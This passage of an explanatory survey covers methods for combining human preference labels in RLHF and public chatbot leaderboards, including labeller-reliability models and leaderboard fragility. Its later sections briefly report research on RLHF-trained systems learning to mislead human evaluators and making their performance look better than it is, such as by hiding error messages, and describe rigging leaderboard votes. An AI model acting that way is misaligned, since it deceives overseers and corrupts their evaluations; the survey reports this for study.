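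Repeat labels from the same people measure only the settled split. Saravanan and colleagues prove that letting people abstain measures the hidden ties, and that both kinds of data are needed to separate all three cases. In their simulations, a program had to decide whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the answers or ask for more information. It did little better than guessing with anonymous forced choices alone, but succeeded reliably when it also had repeat and abstention labels. The amount of data needed is a concern, since most datasets have only a few labels per pair. For the levels of disagreement they simulated, their formula requires about 9,000 repeated judgements and 36,000 ordinary labels to give a 95% guarantee on a single pair. In the simulations themselves, a few dozen repeats and abstention labels were usually enough, alongside 512 ordinary labels.

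Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, propose a different remedy, showing each person three answers. Their argument starts with two equally large groups with exactly opposite tastes. Every pair then splits 50/50, as it would if everyone tossed a coin, so labels can't reveal the groups if each person labels only one pair, even with infinitely many people.

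Three-way choices can distinguish two opposed groups from labellers who choose at random. Suppose half the labellers score three answers at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2. If people choose according to the three-item version of Bradley-Terry, the two outer answers each get 44% of the choices and the middle one gets 12%. If everyone chose at random, each answer would get a third. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012) that one such choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that scores are weighted sums of features, that the features vary enough, and that people's tastes don't affect which answers they see.

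Chidambaram and colleagues show that two-way labels are enough if each person judges many varied pairs, although the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* therefore goes too far when it reports that comparisons of three or more answers are necessary.

In one experiment, simulated people each made one choice among three options. Each person had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. The program alternated between estimating which group each person belonged to and training a model for each group. The table shows how often the best model for each personality predicted the preferences of people with that personality.

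| Training data | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way choices, one model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Two-way choices, grouped | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Three-way choices, grouped | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True groups known, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposite personalities but left most of the problem unsolved. Some of the improvement may come from each choice carrying more information, since picking one answer from three implies two pairwise preferences.

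If the groups are known, Shirali and colleagues recover average benefit by taking one labeller from each group and using only the pairs on which they all agree. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that a labeller prefers Answer 2 to Answer 1 are e raised to the power of that labeller's gap. The chance that everyone prefers Answer 2, divided by the chance that everyone prefers Answer 1, is the product of these odds, or e raised to the power of the sum of the gaps. That sum is the average gap times the number of groups.

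In a test with three simulated groups who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, a reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average benefit on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. However, the method infers the strength of preferences entirely from labellers' errors. If one group loses 1 from an answer and the other gains 10, both reject it only once in about 30,000 comparisons. The estimate depends on how often that happens, so a few careless clicks would ruin it.

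### A spread for every item

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, *distributional preference learning*, estimates how much each item's benefit varies, without trying to find the groups. One version is Thurstone's Case III, in which every item has its own score and spread, except that a neural network predicts both from an answer's text. A second version replaces the normal distribution with probabilities on ten evenly spaced values, so it can represent two opposing camps.

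They tested both on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without indicating to the model which of the two standards each label was based on. In the original data, the type of prompt revealed the standard, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the other one. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The cautious variants in the table score each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises answers with a wide spread.

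| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful answer | Picks more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Score and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

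Estimating a distribution improved results only when the distribution was used cautiously, and this lowered helpfulness by about two percentage points compared with the ordinary model. With only 187 pairs, the fall from 25.1% to 20.3% could be chance, but the fall to 13.4% is more convincing.

The method also detected that the labels mixed two standards. Differences between answers explained 0.89 of the variation in benefit for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for both together. A wide spread can mean either that people want different things or that they find the answer hard to judge, so Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the answers with wide spreads before deciding what to do about them.

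### Should the strongest preferences decide?

The college chatbot's following its majority is a mistake only if average benefit is the right goal. Someone could argue that a rule which ignores strength of preference is fair because each person should count once. Adding up strengths lets one person who gains 100 outweigh 99 people who each lose 1. Labellers who knew that strength counted could also exaggerate without limit, whereas under Borda's rule they can only reorder the items.

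This is a good reason to distrust reported strength of feeling, but it applies less to the cake recipes, because a doctor can confirm an allergy. A baker could rule out recipes with almonds and let people vote on the rest. Shirali and colleagues use average benefit but call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

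*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that the right way to combine labels depends on what they are for. If labellers stand in for the system's designers, it makes sense to remove those whose views differ too much from the designers'. If their labels are evidence about some fact, a well-informed minority may deserve more weight than the majority. If labellers have the authority to decide on the public's behalf, a majority ranking is easier to defend, but only when they represent the public. The college chatbot does not meet this condition, because its labellers are its customers, who are richer than students in general.

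## Can a model learn which labellers to trust?

If labels are evidence about some fact, a careful labeller's vote should count for more than a careless one's. Several statistical models use the labels alone to estimate how much weight each labeller should get, mostly by measuring how often that labeller agrees with the others. This works when labellers err independently, but it fails when most make the same mistake or when some have different preferences.

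### What a vote is worth

Suppose that one of two answers is correct, that neither is more likely beforehand, and that labellers err independently. A vote from someone who is right with probability *q* multiplies the odds on the chosen answer by q/(1 − q). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each vote deserves a weight of

log(q / (1 − q)).

A labeller who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so five of them together have 2.03. If the 90% labeller disagrees with all five, the 90% labeller is still slightly more likely to be right (54%), but would more likely be wrong if a sixth joined them. A labeller who tosses a coin has a weight of zero. One who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20 and is as useful as the 90% labeller, because we can reverse their votes.

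Giving every labeller equal weight can be less accurate than discarding some of the labels. If two labellers who are each right 60% of the time join the one who is right 90% of the time, the majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time.

These weights depend heavily on the labellers making their errors independently. If the five 60% labellers all believe the same myth about salt and yeast and always vote together, their five votes should count as one, with a weight of 0.41.

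### Scoring labellers without an answer key

Scoring the labellers requires the right answers, which have to be worked out using those same scores. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patients' records, where nobody knows the patient's true response. Their method, which they call "slow but sure", guesses the answers, scores the observers against the guesses, uses the scores to improve the guesses, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

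Here is one round for three labellers, A, B and C, who judge the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 44 pairs. A is outvoted on 12, B on 14 and C on 30.

We start by assuming that the majority is always right. A then has an accuracy of 88%, B 86% and C 70%, which gives weights of 1.99, 1.82 and 0.85. Next we use the weights to work out how likely the majority is to be right. When A and B outvote C, their lead is 1.99 + 1.82 − 0.85 = 2.96, which gives a 95% chance that they are right. When B and C outvote A, the lead is only 0.67, which gives a 66% chance. The chance is 74% when A and C outvote B, and 99% when all three agree.

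Finally, we score the labellers again, counting each pair by these chances. A's expected number of correct labels is

44 × 0.99 + 12 × 0.34 + 14 × 0.74 + 30 × 0.95 = 86.5.

| Estimated accuracy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 88.0% | 86.0% | 70.0% |
| After one round | 86.5% | 83.7% | 63.3% |
| After many rounds | 90.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% |

We can check the accuracies in the last row by hand. They imply that A and B should agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs, and they did. The other two agreement rates, 58% and 56%, also match. A's weight is now larger than B's and C's together, so the method chooses A's label on the 12 pairs where B and C outvoted A.

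Two labellers would not have been enough, because their rate of agreement is a single number and cannot determine two accuracies. Even with three labellers, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% fit the votes as well as 90%, 80% and 60% do, if every correct answer is reversed. The votes cannot rule this out, so we have to assume that labellers are right more often than wrong.

In *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, Gupta and Narayanan (2018) apply the same procedure to comparisons, with a separate chance of flipping a label for each labeller. They also train a model to predict the better item from the items' features, and treat its prediction as another vote. This should help most when a pair has few labels.

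### Reversed answers and dull judgement

Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, a fitted ranking model can be used to check a labeller even on pairs that nobody else judged, because its item scores link the pairs.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced a model of this kind called Crowd-BT. The probability that labeller *k* prefers item *i* to item *j* is

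η(k) p(i, j) + (1 − η(k)) p(j, i),

where p(i, j) is the Bradley-Terry win probability and η(k) is the chance that the labeller reports the true preference. This is the earlier flip model with a separate flip rate, 1 − η, for each person. Labels from someone with an η of 1/2 have no effect on the scores. An η near zero means that the labeller nearly always reverses the answer, through malice or because they misread the instructions, and the fit then turns their labels round.

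The likelihood can have several peaks, so the starting point matters. Chen and colleagues start with every η at 1, which works if most labellers are good, and then alternate between updating the scores and updating the ηs. They also add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, which keeps all the scores finite. In one version, the program selects each new pair and the labeller who will compare it. That version reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the total labelling cost.

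Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, vary the size of the misjudgements instead. Each labeller *u* has a sharpness γ(u), and their impressions fluctuate less the sharper they are. The win probability is

F(γ(u) × [s(i) − s(j)]),

where F is the normal curve for a Thurstone version and the logistic curve for a Bradley-Terry version. A negative γ describes someone who reliably reports the opposite of the true order. Doubling every score and halving every γ changes nothing, so the scale has to be fixed by convention. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* presents another way to fit the Bradley-Terry version, again by alternating between the items and the labellers.

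*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) sets the two formulas side by side. They describe different kinds of labeller behaviour, as the table shows for one labeller who follows Bradley-Terry, one who follows Crowd-BT with an η of 0.8, and one who follows Jin and colleagues' logistic version with a γ of 0.5.

| Gap | Ordinary labeller | Reverses 20% of answers | Half as sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 62% |
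| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 95% |

The last two labellers are almost impossible to tell apart on close pairs. On distant pairs, the one who reverses answers still errs a fifth of the time, as a careless clicker would, while the less sharp one rarely errs. Crowd-BT therefore suits labellers who make careless slips, while a model that gives each labeller a sharpness suits those who misjudge the items. Jin and colleagues prefer their sharpness model because it keeps Thurstone's account of where errors come from and extends naturally to rankings of three or more items.

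The two models also imply that a label gives different amounts of information. On a close pair, a label from the person who reverses 20% of answers gives 36% as much information about the gap as an ordinary label, while one from the person who is half as sharp gives 25% as much.

### Tests on real labellers

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if labellers differ in sharpness, estimating each person's γ gives more precise scores than assuming everyone has the same γ. The proof assumes that there are enough labels and that they follow Jin and colleagues' model.

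Modelling differences between labellers improved the ranking only slightly in a partly simulated test by Xie and colleagues. They ranked 490 documents by reading difficulty, using a dataset of 12,728 comparisons by 624 people. Kendall's tau with the known reading levels was 0.340 for plain Bradley-Terry, 0.354 for Crowd-BT, and between 0.368 and 0.375 for three models that fit a separate sharpness for each labeller. The increase from 0.340 to 0.375 means that roughly two more pairs in every hundred are in the right order.

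The second step made about as much difference as the first. It adjusted a computer model's scores for the documents as little as possible to make them follow the human ranking, averaging the scores of neighbours that were out of order. The combination reached a tau of 0.410, compared with 0.399 for the computer model and 0.375 for the best human ranking. When 300 people compared images by the number of dots in them, the combination reached 0.943, compared with 0.922 for either source alone.

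The gains are modest partly because most people give few labels. The reading-level dataset has about 20 per person, so an estimated accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and the labeller's proper weight could easily be from 0.4 to 1.4. Someone who is right 60% of the time has an 8% chance of getting five out of five labels right, which would give them an infinite weight.

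Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, deal with this by adding prior assumptions, which work like a few imaginary labels that pull extreme estimates back towards the middle. In their model, a labeller follows Bradley-Terry with probability *q* and otherwise tosses a coin:

q × p(i, j) + (1 − q) × 1/2.

This is Crowd-BT with η equal to (1 + q)/2. Since η can't fall below 1/2, the model can ignore a labeller's answers but can't reverse them.

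The researchers tested it on comparisons of 28 image-compression systems. Some labellers had passed checks of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and screen. The researchers redrew the set of labellers at random 10,000 times and counted how often each method's top system matched the top system on the official leaderboard of an image-compression contest.

| Labellers | Bradley-Terry, all labellers alike | Crowd-BT | Aczel and colleagues |
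|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| Both groups | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

Modelling the labellers helped a great deal in finding the winner when some labellers were poor, but it made almost no difference to the rest of the order. For the unscreened group, Kendall's tau was 0.837, 0.838 and 0.843 across the models. Plain Bradley-Terry with screened labellers did far better than any model with unscreened ones, although the groups differ in size, so screening may not explain the whole difference.

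Crowd-BT can do worse than a model that ignores labeller reliability. On a dataset of more than 100,000 chatbot comparisons, it found the top chatbot in 82.7% of redraws, compared with 97.4% for plain Bradley-Terry and 98.5% for the new model. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells rankings of this kind and paid for the image study. The reference leaderboards also come from human labels, so these tests measure how well a method reproduces a consensus that may be wrong.

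Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, bring Crowd-BT's formula into the training of language models, under a name they also give as Robust Preference Optimization. The language model being trained takes the place of the item scores. If it gives a label probability *p*, and the labeller's reliability is η, the chance that the label is correct is

w = ηp / (ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)).

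Training then uses the label as given with weight *w* and the reversed label with weight 1 − *w*. The labeller's new η is the average *w* of their labels. If η is 0.9 and *p* is 5%, *w* is 32%, so the reversed label gets the larger weight, 68%.

Adding this step improved all four training methods tested. For direct preference optimisation with a 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge and corrects for length, and from 12.4% to 14.7% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The results depend on the starting value of η. The best value was 0.9. With 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was about 31%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard was no better than without the step.

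The main experiments also don't test whether the method can tell good labellers from bad. The datasets do not identify labellers, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one person. They argue that this is reasonable because two labellers can be replaced by one with their average reliability. That is true of the pooled labels, but averaging removes the differences between labellers that a reliability model is meant to capture. Labellers who are right 95% and 55% of the time should get weights of 2.94 and 0.20, but averaging their reliability gives both a weight of 1.10. In a separate test with two simulated labellers, the method did track the difference as the researchers added errors to one labeller's labels, though such artificial noise is the easiest kind to detect.

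### When the dissenter is right

Aczel and colleagues check their quality scores against how much each labeller agrees with the final ranking, and find a correlation of 0.72 in the unscreened group. But the formula gives higher scores to labellers who agree with the ranking, so the correlation would appear whether the labellers who disagreed were careless, had different tastes or were the only ones looking closely.

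The cake recipes show how this can discard a minority's labels. Sixty people rank them A, B, C, D, and the forty with an almond allergy move A to last place. Suppose everyone compares all six pairs without mistakes. Plain Bradley-Terry puts B first. The best Crowd-BT fit puts A first, with an η of 1 for each of the sixty. The other forty agree with that order on three of the six pairs, the same as random guessing would on average, so the model gives them the η of a spammer, 1/2, and their labels don't affect the ranking.

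Crowd-BT does even worse when labellers have opposite tastes. If 70 people rank some items in one order and 30 rank them in the reverse order, it gives the 30 an η of zero and counts their labels as votes for the order they reject, so it treats the 70/30 split as unanimous.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that people legitimately disagree, but they call such disagreement "functionally equivalent to noise" for a method that seeks one shared preference. Xie and colleagues limit their method to cases where disagreement reflects expertise, such as couriers judging how hard a delivery route is. That limit is sensible, but you can't tell from the labels alone whether a use of the method stays within it; you would need repeat labels from the same people.

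Even repeat labels don't help when labellers share a bias. Suppose labeller A is always right, B and C always pick the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. B and C agree on every pair, and A agrees with them on 60. Dawid and Skene's method gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 60%, but the true figures are 60% for B and C and 100% for A. Adding more pairs, or more labellers like B and C, only increases the method's confidence in the wrong estimates.

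### How strong are shared biases?

Always picking the longer answer matches 57.1% of Chatbot Arena labels. It would match the same share if 14% of labels went to the longer answer regardless of content and the rest were unrelated to length. Some of that 14% may not be bias.

Position has a much larger effect on some AI judges. Gemma-3-4B, the small model in Brocai and Becker's study, usually changed its verdict on readability when the two texts swapped places, so it presumably chose the same position both times on most pairs.

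Labellers can miss mistakes in text with a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that a text's assertiveness changed how many factual errors labellers reported, so asking them to check facts separately doesn't remove the bias.

Training an AI system on human approval can make such biases worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a system's answers were correct, before and after it had been trained on human feedback. After training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming tasks. The system had become more convincing but no better at the tasks. A labeller's accuracy therefore depends partly on what produced the answers, so a model can't estimate it once and treat it as fixed.

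*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies training on human feedback when people see only part of what a system did. It proves conditions under which this training is guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, puts extra effort into making an impression, or both. For instance, a coding assistant could make its performance look better by hiding its error messages. Everyone who saw the clean output would make the same mistake, so comparing labellers with one another wouldn't reveal it.

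### Adding the bias to the model

If we can name a bias and measure what triggers it, we can add it to Bradley-Terry as an extra term. For position, the probability that the item shown first wins becomes

σ(s(i) − s(j) + δ),

where σ is the logistic function and δ is the advantage of being first. Sports statisticians use the same term for playing at home. Estimating δ is easy if the order is random, and nobody would argue that being shown first makes an answer better.

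Length is harder. The corresponding term is β × [ℓ(i) − ℓ(j)], where ℓ is an answer's length. But

s(i) − s(j) + β[ℓ(i) − ℓ(j)] = [s(i) + βℓ(i)] − [s(j) + βℓ(j)],

so if each item has one fixed length, every value of β fits the labels equally well, with the scores adjusting to compensate. The correction works only when the same item appears at different lengths, as when the items are AI models that each write many answers. Even then, β measures the effect of length on labels, and it includes any real benefit of a fuller answer. Subtracting all of it would penalise a model for being thorough. A confident tone has the further problem that someone must first find a way to measure it.

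### Test items with known answers

One way to check labellers directly is to mix in some pairs whose right answer is known. When many labellers may be bad, Chen and colleagues suggest starting each labeller's η at their score on a handful of these pairs.

A handful of test items doesn't separate accurate labellers from inaccurate ones very well. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, 17% of labellers with 60% accuracy pass and 7% of those with 90% accuracy fail. Ten test items per person would also increase the number of labels by half in a dataset like the one on reading levels.

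The choice of test items matters more than their number. Obvious pairs catch people who aren't paying attention, but a labeller who always picks the longer answer passes unless the test includes pairs whose longer answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues note that if no expert is available, the test could use pairs on which more than ten labellers voted and at least 90% agreed. Such a test would fail anyone who resisted a bias that nine in ten labellers share. The eyesight and screen checks in the image study avoid this problem because they measure whether people can see the differences, not whether they agree with others, but they can't detect a bias among people who see well.

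Matters of taste have no right answer to test labellers against. An instruction such as "prefer the accurate answer to the friendly one" creates a right answer, but the test then measures whether labellers follow the instruction.

### Modelling what labellers can know

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes changing the Bradley-Terry model to account for how likely a person's label is to match their true preference, given their knowledge and ability to judge. In a setting where people were likely to give unreliable labels, models trained this way gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

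One simple version of the adjustment gives labellers a low sharpness, γ, on pairs they can't judge, such as two answers about a rare disease. If the model also learns from accurate labels on other pairs to score factually correct answers higher, the doubtful labels then have less influence. But low sharpness treats errors as random guesses, so it can make a shared bias worse when a pair's scores depend only on its own labels. If 60% of labellers favour the wrong answer, ordinary Bradley-Terry gives that answer a lead of 0.41. Setting γ to 0.25 raises the lead to 1.62, because at that sharpness it takes a larger difference in score to produce a 60% majority.

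*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* instead models what evaluators believe. The labeller who thinks salt feeds yeast picks the flawed baking answer. An ordinary reward model treats her label as evidence that people like that answer, mistake included. Someone who knew about her belief could interpret the label as a preference for accurate, thorough advice, and train the chatbot to give advice that really is accurate.

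This requires knowing what each labeller believed, and the paper analyses when ambiguity remains even with a model of those beliefs. It also proposes a looser requirement that reduces the need for an exact model, and offers a preliminary suggestion to use the internal representations of existing AI models. The label alone isn't enough because, in the baking example, the labeller who spotted the mistake about salt and chose Answer 2 anyway gave the same label as the one who believed it. Inferring from his choice that he preferred accuracy would be wrong.

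## How far do bad labels move a public ranking of AI models?

Public leaderboards collect labels from anonymous website visitors, so their operators know very little about what the labellers believe. Changing a handful of votes can decide which of two nearly equal AI models ranks higher, but moving a model many places takes a much larger share of the votes. The order also depends on who votes, and collecting more votes from the same kind of visitor doesn't remove that dependence.

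### From votes to places

On Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie before the site reveals the names. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site's operators turned votes into a ranking at the time. The operators fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. They then resampled the votes many times and refitted the scores each time, which gave each model's score a confidence interval. A model's rank was 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several models could share a rank.

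The comparisons are unbalanced because the site favours new models and pairs whose order is uncertain, as Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) note in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. They also note that the site's filters are better at catching bots than at telling careful visitors from careless ones.

### Experts against crowdworkers

Jha tested whether the choice of labellers changes a ranking, using the labels that MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts gave to the same answers from six models. The two experts on each comparison disagreed half the time, so a group's "majority" label often depends on a tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the labellers within each group were unanimous. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%, but the six models ranked in the same order with either group's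 labels.

A second dataset, MT-Bench, gave almost the same result. Its authors and a group of recruited experts both judged answers to its 80 test questions. The two groups picked opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, and again none of the six models changed rank.

On the full MultiPref set, the share of reversed winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the tie-breaking rule. Four of the five approaches Jha tried, including the one that avoids tie-breaking, left the ranking unchanged. The fifth moved four of the six models. Jha attributes this to the labels in the data favouring the second answer by 1.78 to 1.

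The reversals barely change the ranking because most of them cancel out. Each model is in about 960 of the unanimous comparisons, and the two groups name opposite winners in about 88 of those. If each reversal is as likely to help a model as to hurt it, the typical net effect is the square root of 88, or about 9 wins. That changes the model's win rate by about 1 percentage point.

Reversals at this rate could occur even if experts and crowdworkers judged the same way. Suppose that everyone has an 18% chance of picking the less popular answer. Two people then agree about 70% of the time, which is typical for chatbot answers. If two experts and two crowdworkers label each comparison, the experts would pick a different winner from the crowdworkers on about 9% of the comparisons where the experts agree with each other and so do the crowdworkers.

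The changes in win rates are better evidence of a real difference between the groups. Switching from experts to crowdworkers moved the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the disagreements were random and mostly cancelled out, the standard deviation would be about 1 point. The groups therefore probably favour different models to some extent. However, this calculation treats all labels as independent, and labels from the same person are not, so luck could explain more of the shift than the calculation suggests.

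### From six models to twenty

Two neighbouring models swap places if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between their win rates. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. The gaps in the MultiPref ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so the closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping but did not swap.

Jha then estimated the chance that changing the labellers displaces at least one model on a larger leaderboard.

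| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

The extrapolation assumes that the shifts are independent between models, roughly normal, and as large on a big leaderboard as on a small one. It also spreads the models evenly over the same 20-point range of win rates.

As a check, Jha resampled the MultiPref comparisons and found that the two groups' rankings differed in 28% of the resamples, the same as the table's estimate for six models. This match is weaker support than it seems, because the estimate assumes that the models are evenly spaced. With the real, uneven gaps and the other assumptions unchanged, the chance that the rankings differ is more than 60%. Resampling also keeps the same labellers, so it can't be used to predict what a new group would do.

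Jha regards the figures as lower bounds because models on real leaderboards cluster more tightly, but they could be too high for two reasons. First, part of the 1.9-point shift is luck. Subtracting 1 point of luck in quadrature leaves 1.6 points, which lowers the three probabilities to about 0.18, 0.80 and 0.999. Second, a leaderboard with more models may cover a wider range. Twenty models spread over 60 points instead of 20 would have a 0.89 chance of at least one displacement. The conclusion for twenty models holds in both cases.

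But one displaced model is a small change. Under Jha's assumptions, the two rankings of twenty models would order about 13 of the 190 pairs differently on average, which is a Kendall tau of 0.86. Most of those pairs would be close neighbours.

### Careless and hostile votes

Zhao and colleagues took a public set of about 57,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, replaced some of the votes with random ones, and tracked three models originally ranked 21st, 36th and 39th. With 1% random votes, one of them moved two places. With 5%, all three moved one or two places. With 10%, the model originally ranked 39th rose five places, the one ranked 36th fell five, and the one ranked 21st stayed where it was.

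With balanced comparisons and unlimited votes, random voting would not change the order. One model rose while another fell, which suggests luck in a part of the ranking where scores are close. The three models together appear in less than a tenth of the votes, so they average at most about 1,900 votes each. Even if all 1,900 votes were careful, a win rate based on them would have a standard error of more than 1 percentage point.

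Hostile votes all push in one direction. When Zhao and colleagues gave 10% of the votes to someone promoting one of three models, the promoted model rose by 4, 7 or at least 9 places, depending on the model. At 100%, it finished first or second, which suggests that the percentages refer to comparisons involving the promoted model and not to all votes on the site. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulation, in which adding about 27,000 hostile votes to 1.7 million real ones raised one model 15 places.

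Careless voters are hard to identify by how often they disagree with others. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to judge essay-like answers on points such as reasoning and style, but the students still agreed little, with kappas between −0.12 and 0.27. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models with other people's, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about the models.

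### Removing two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change the top-ranked model. Testing every subset would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and refitted the scores to check the result. On the same public set of votes, removing two of the 57,477 (0.003%) swapped the top two models. In each removed vote, one of those two models had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Nobody knows whether the visitors clicked carelessly or preferred the weaker model's answer. Removing three votes changed the top five.

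In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) also tried reversing votes and adding new ones. The table shows how many changes each research team needed to replace the top-ranked model in four sets of human votes.

| Leaderboard | Votes | Removed, Huang and colleagues | Removed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
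|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Neither method is certain to find the smallest set of votes that changes the ranking, so each number is an upper limit. On WebDev Arena, for instance, one team needed ten times as many removals as the other. Reversing a vote removes it and adds the opposite one, so changing the ranking usually takes about half as many reversals as removals.

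These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the votes were hand-picked. When Huang and colleagues instead removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575) in each of 100 trials, the leader stayed the same in 77 of them. On every other leaderboard they tested, the leader stayed the same in all 100 trials.

A rough calculation shows why removing a few hand-picked votes can be enough to change the leader. Let *I* be the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over a model's comparisons, where *p* is its win probability in each. In a Bradley-Terry fit, removing one surprising loss raises the model's score by about 1/*I*, and the standard error of the score is about 1/√*I*. A model with 5,000 votes might have an *I* of 1,000. Removing two surprising losses would then raise its score by about 0.002, far less than the standard error of 0.032. So if removing two votes changes the leader, the top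 two models were practically tied.

By the same arithmetic, overturning a lead of *z* standard errors takes about *z*√*I* well-chosen removals. For the model with 5,000 votes, about 63 removals would overturn a lead of two standard errors. The number of removals needed grows only with the square root of the number of votes, so the share of votes needed shrinks as a leaderboard grows, even when the lead is statistically clear.

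Ranking by confidence intervals gives limited protection against bad labels. Under Chatbot Arena's interval rule, Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes to change which models shared first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower model's whole interval must end up above the higher model's. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but on several leaderboards changing fewer than 5% of the votes was still enough.

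Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was sturdier because experts judged answers to carefully written questions. It also has only six models, which may be further apart. Leaderboards with AI judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those with human judges.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing one influential model from a leaderboard, as operators do when a developer retires it, can also reorder many of the others, even if the votes between the remaining models stay the same. Comparisons with such a model help link the scores of models that are seldom compared directly.

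### Other noise models on the same votes

If the Bradley-Terry curve were badly wrong for chatbot votes, a better noise model should give a noticeably different ranking. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) fitted 30 noise models to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots. Some were standard versions of Bradley-Terry and its extensions for ties. Others let the tie rate vary from pair to pair or, as in Thurstone's full law, gave each chatbot its own spread and allowed correlations between the fluctuations of different chatbots.

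The order changed very little. Kendall's tau between any two of the 30 rankings was at least 0.96, so two rankings disagreed on the order of at most 2% of the pairs of chatbots, or about 165 out of 8,256. The chatbots at the top kept their places, and most of the changes were lower down.

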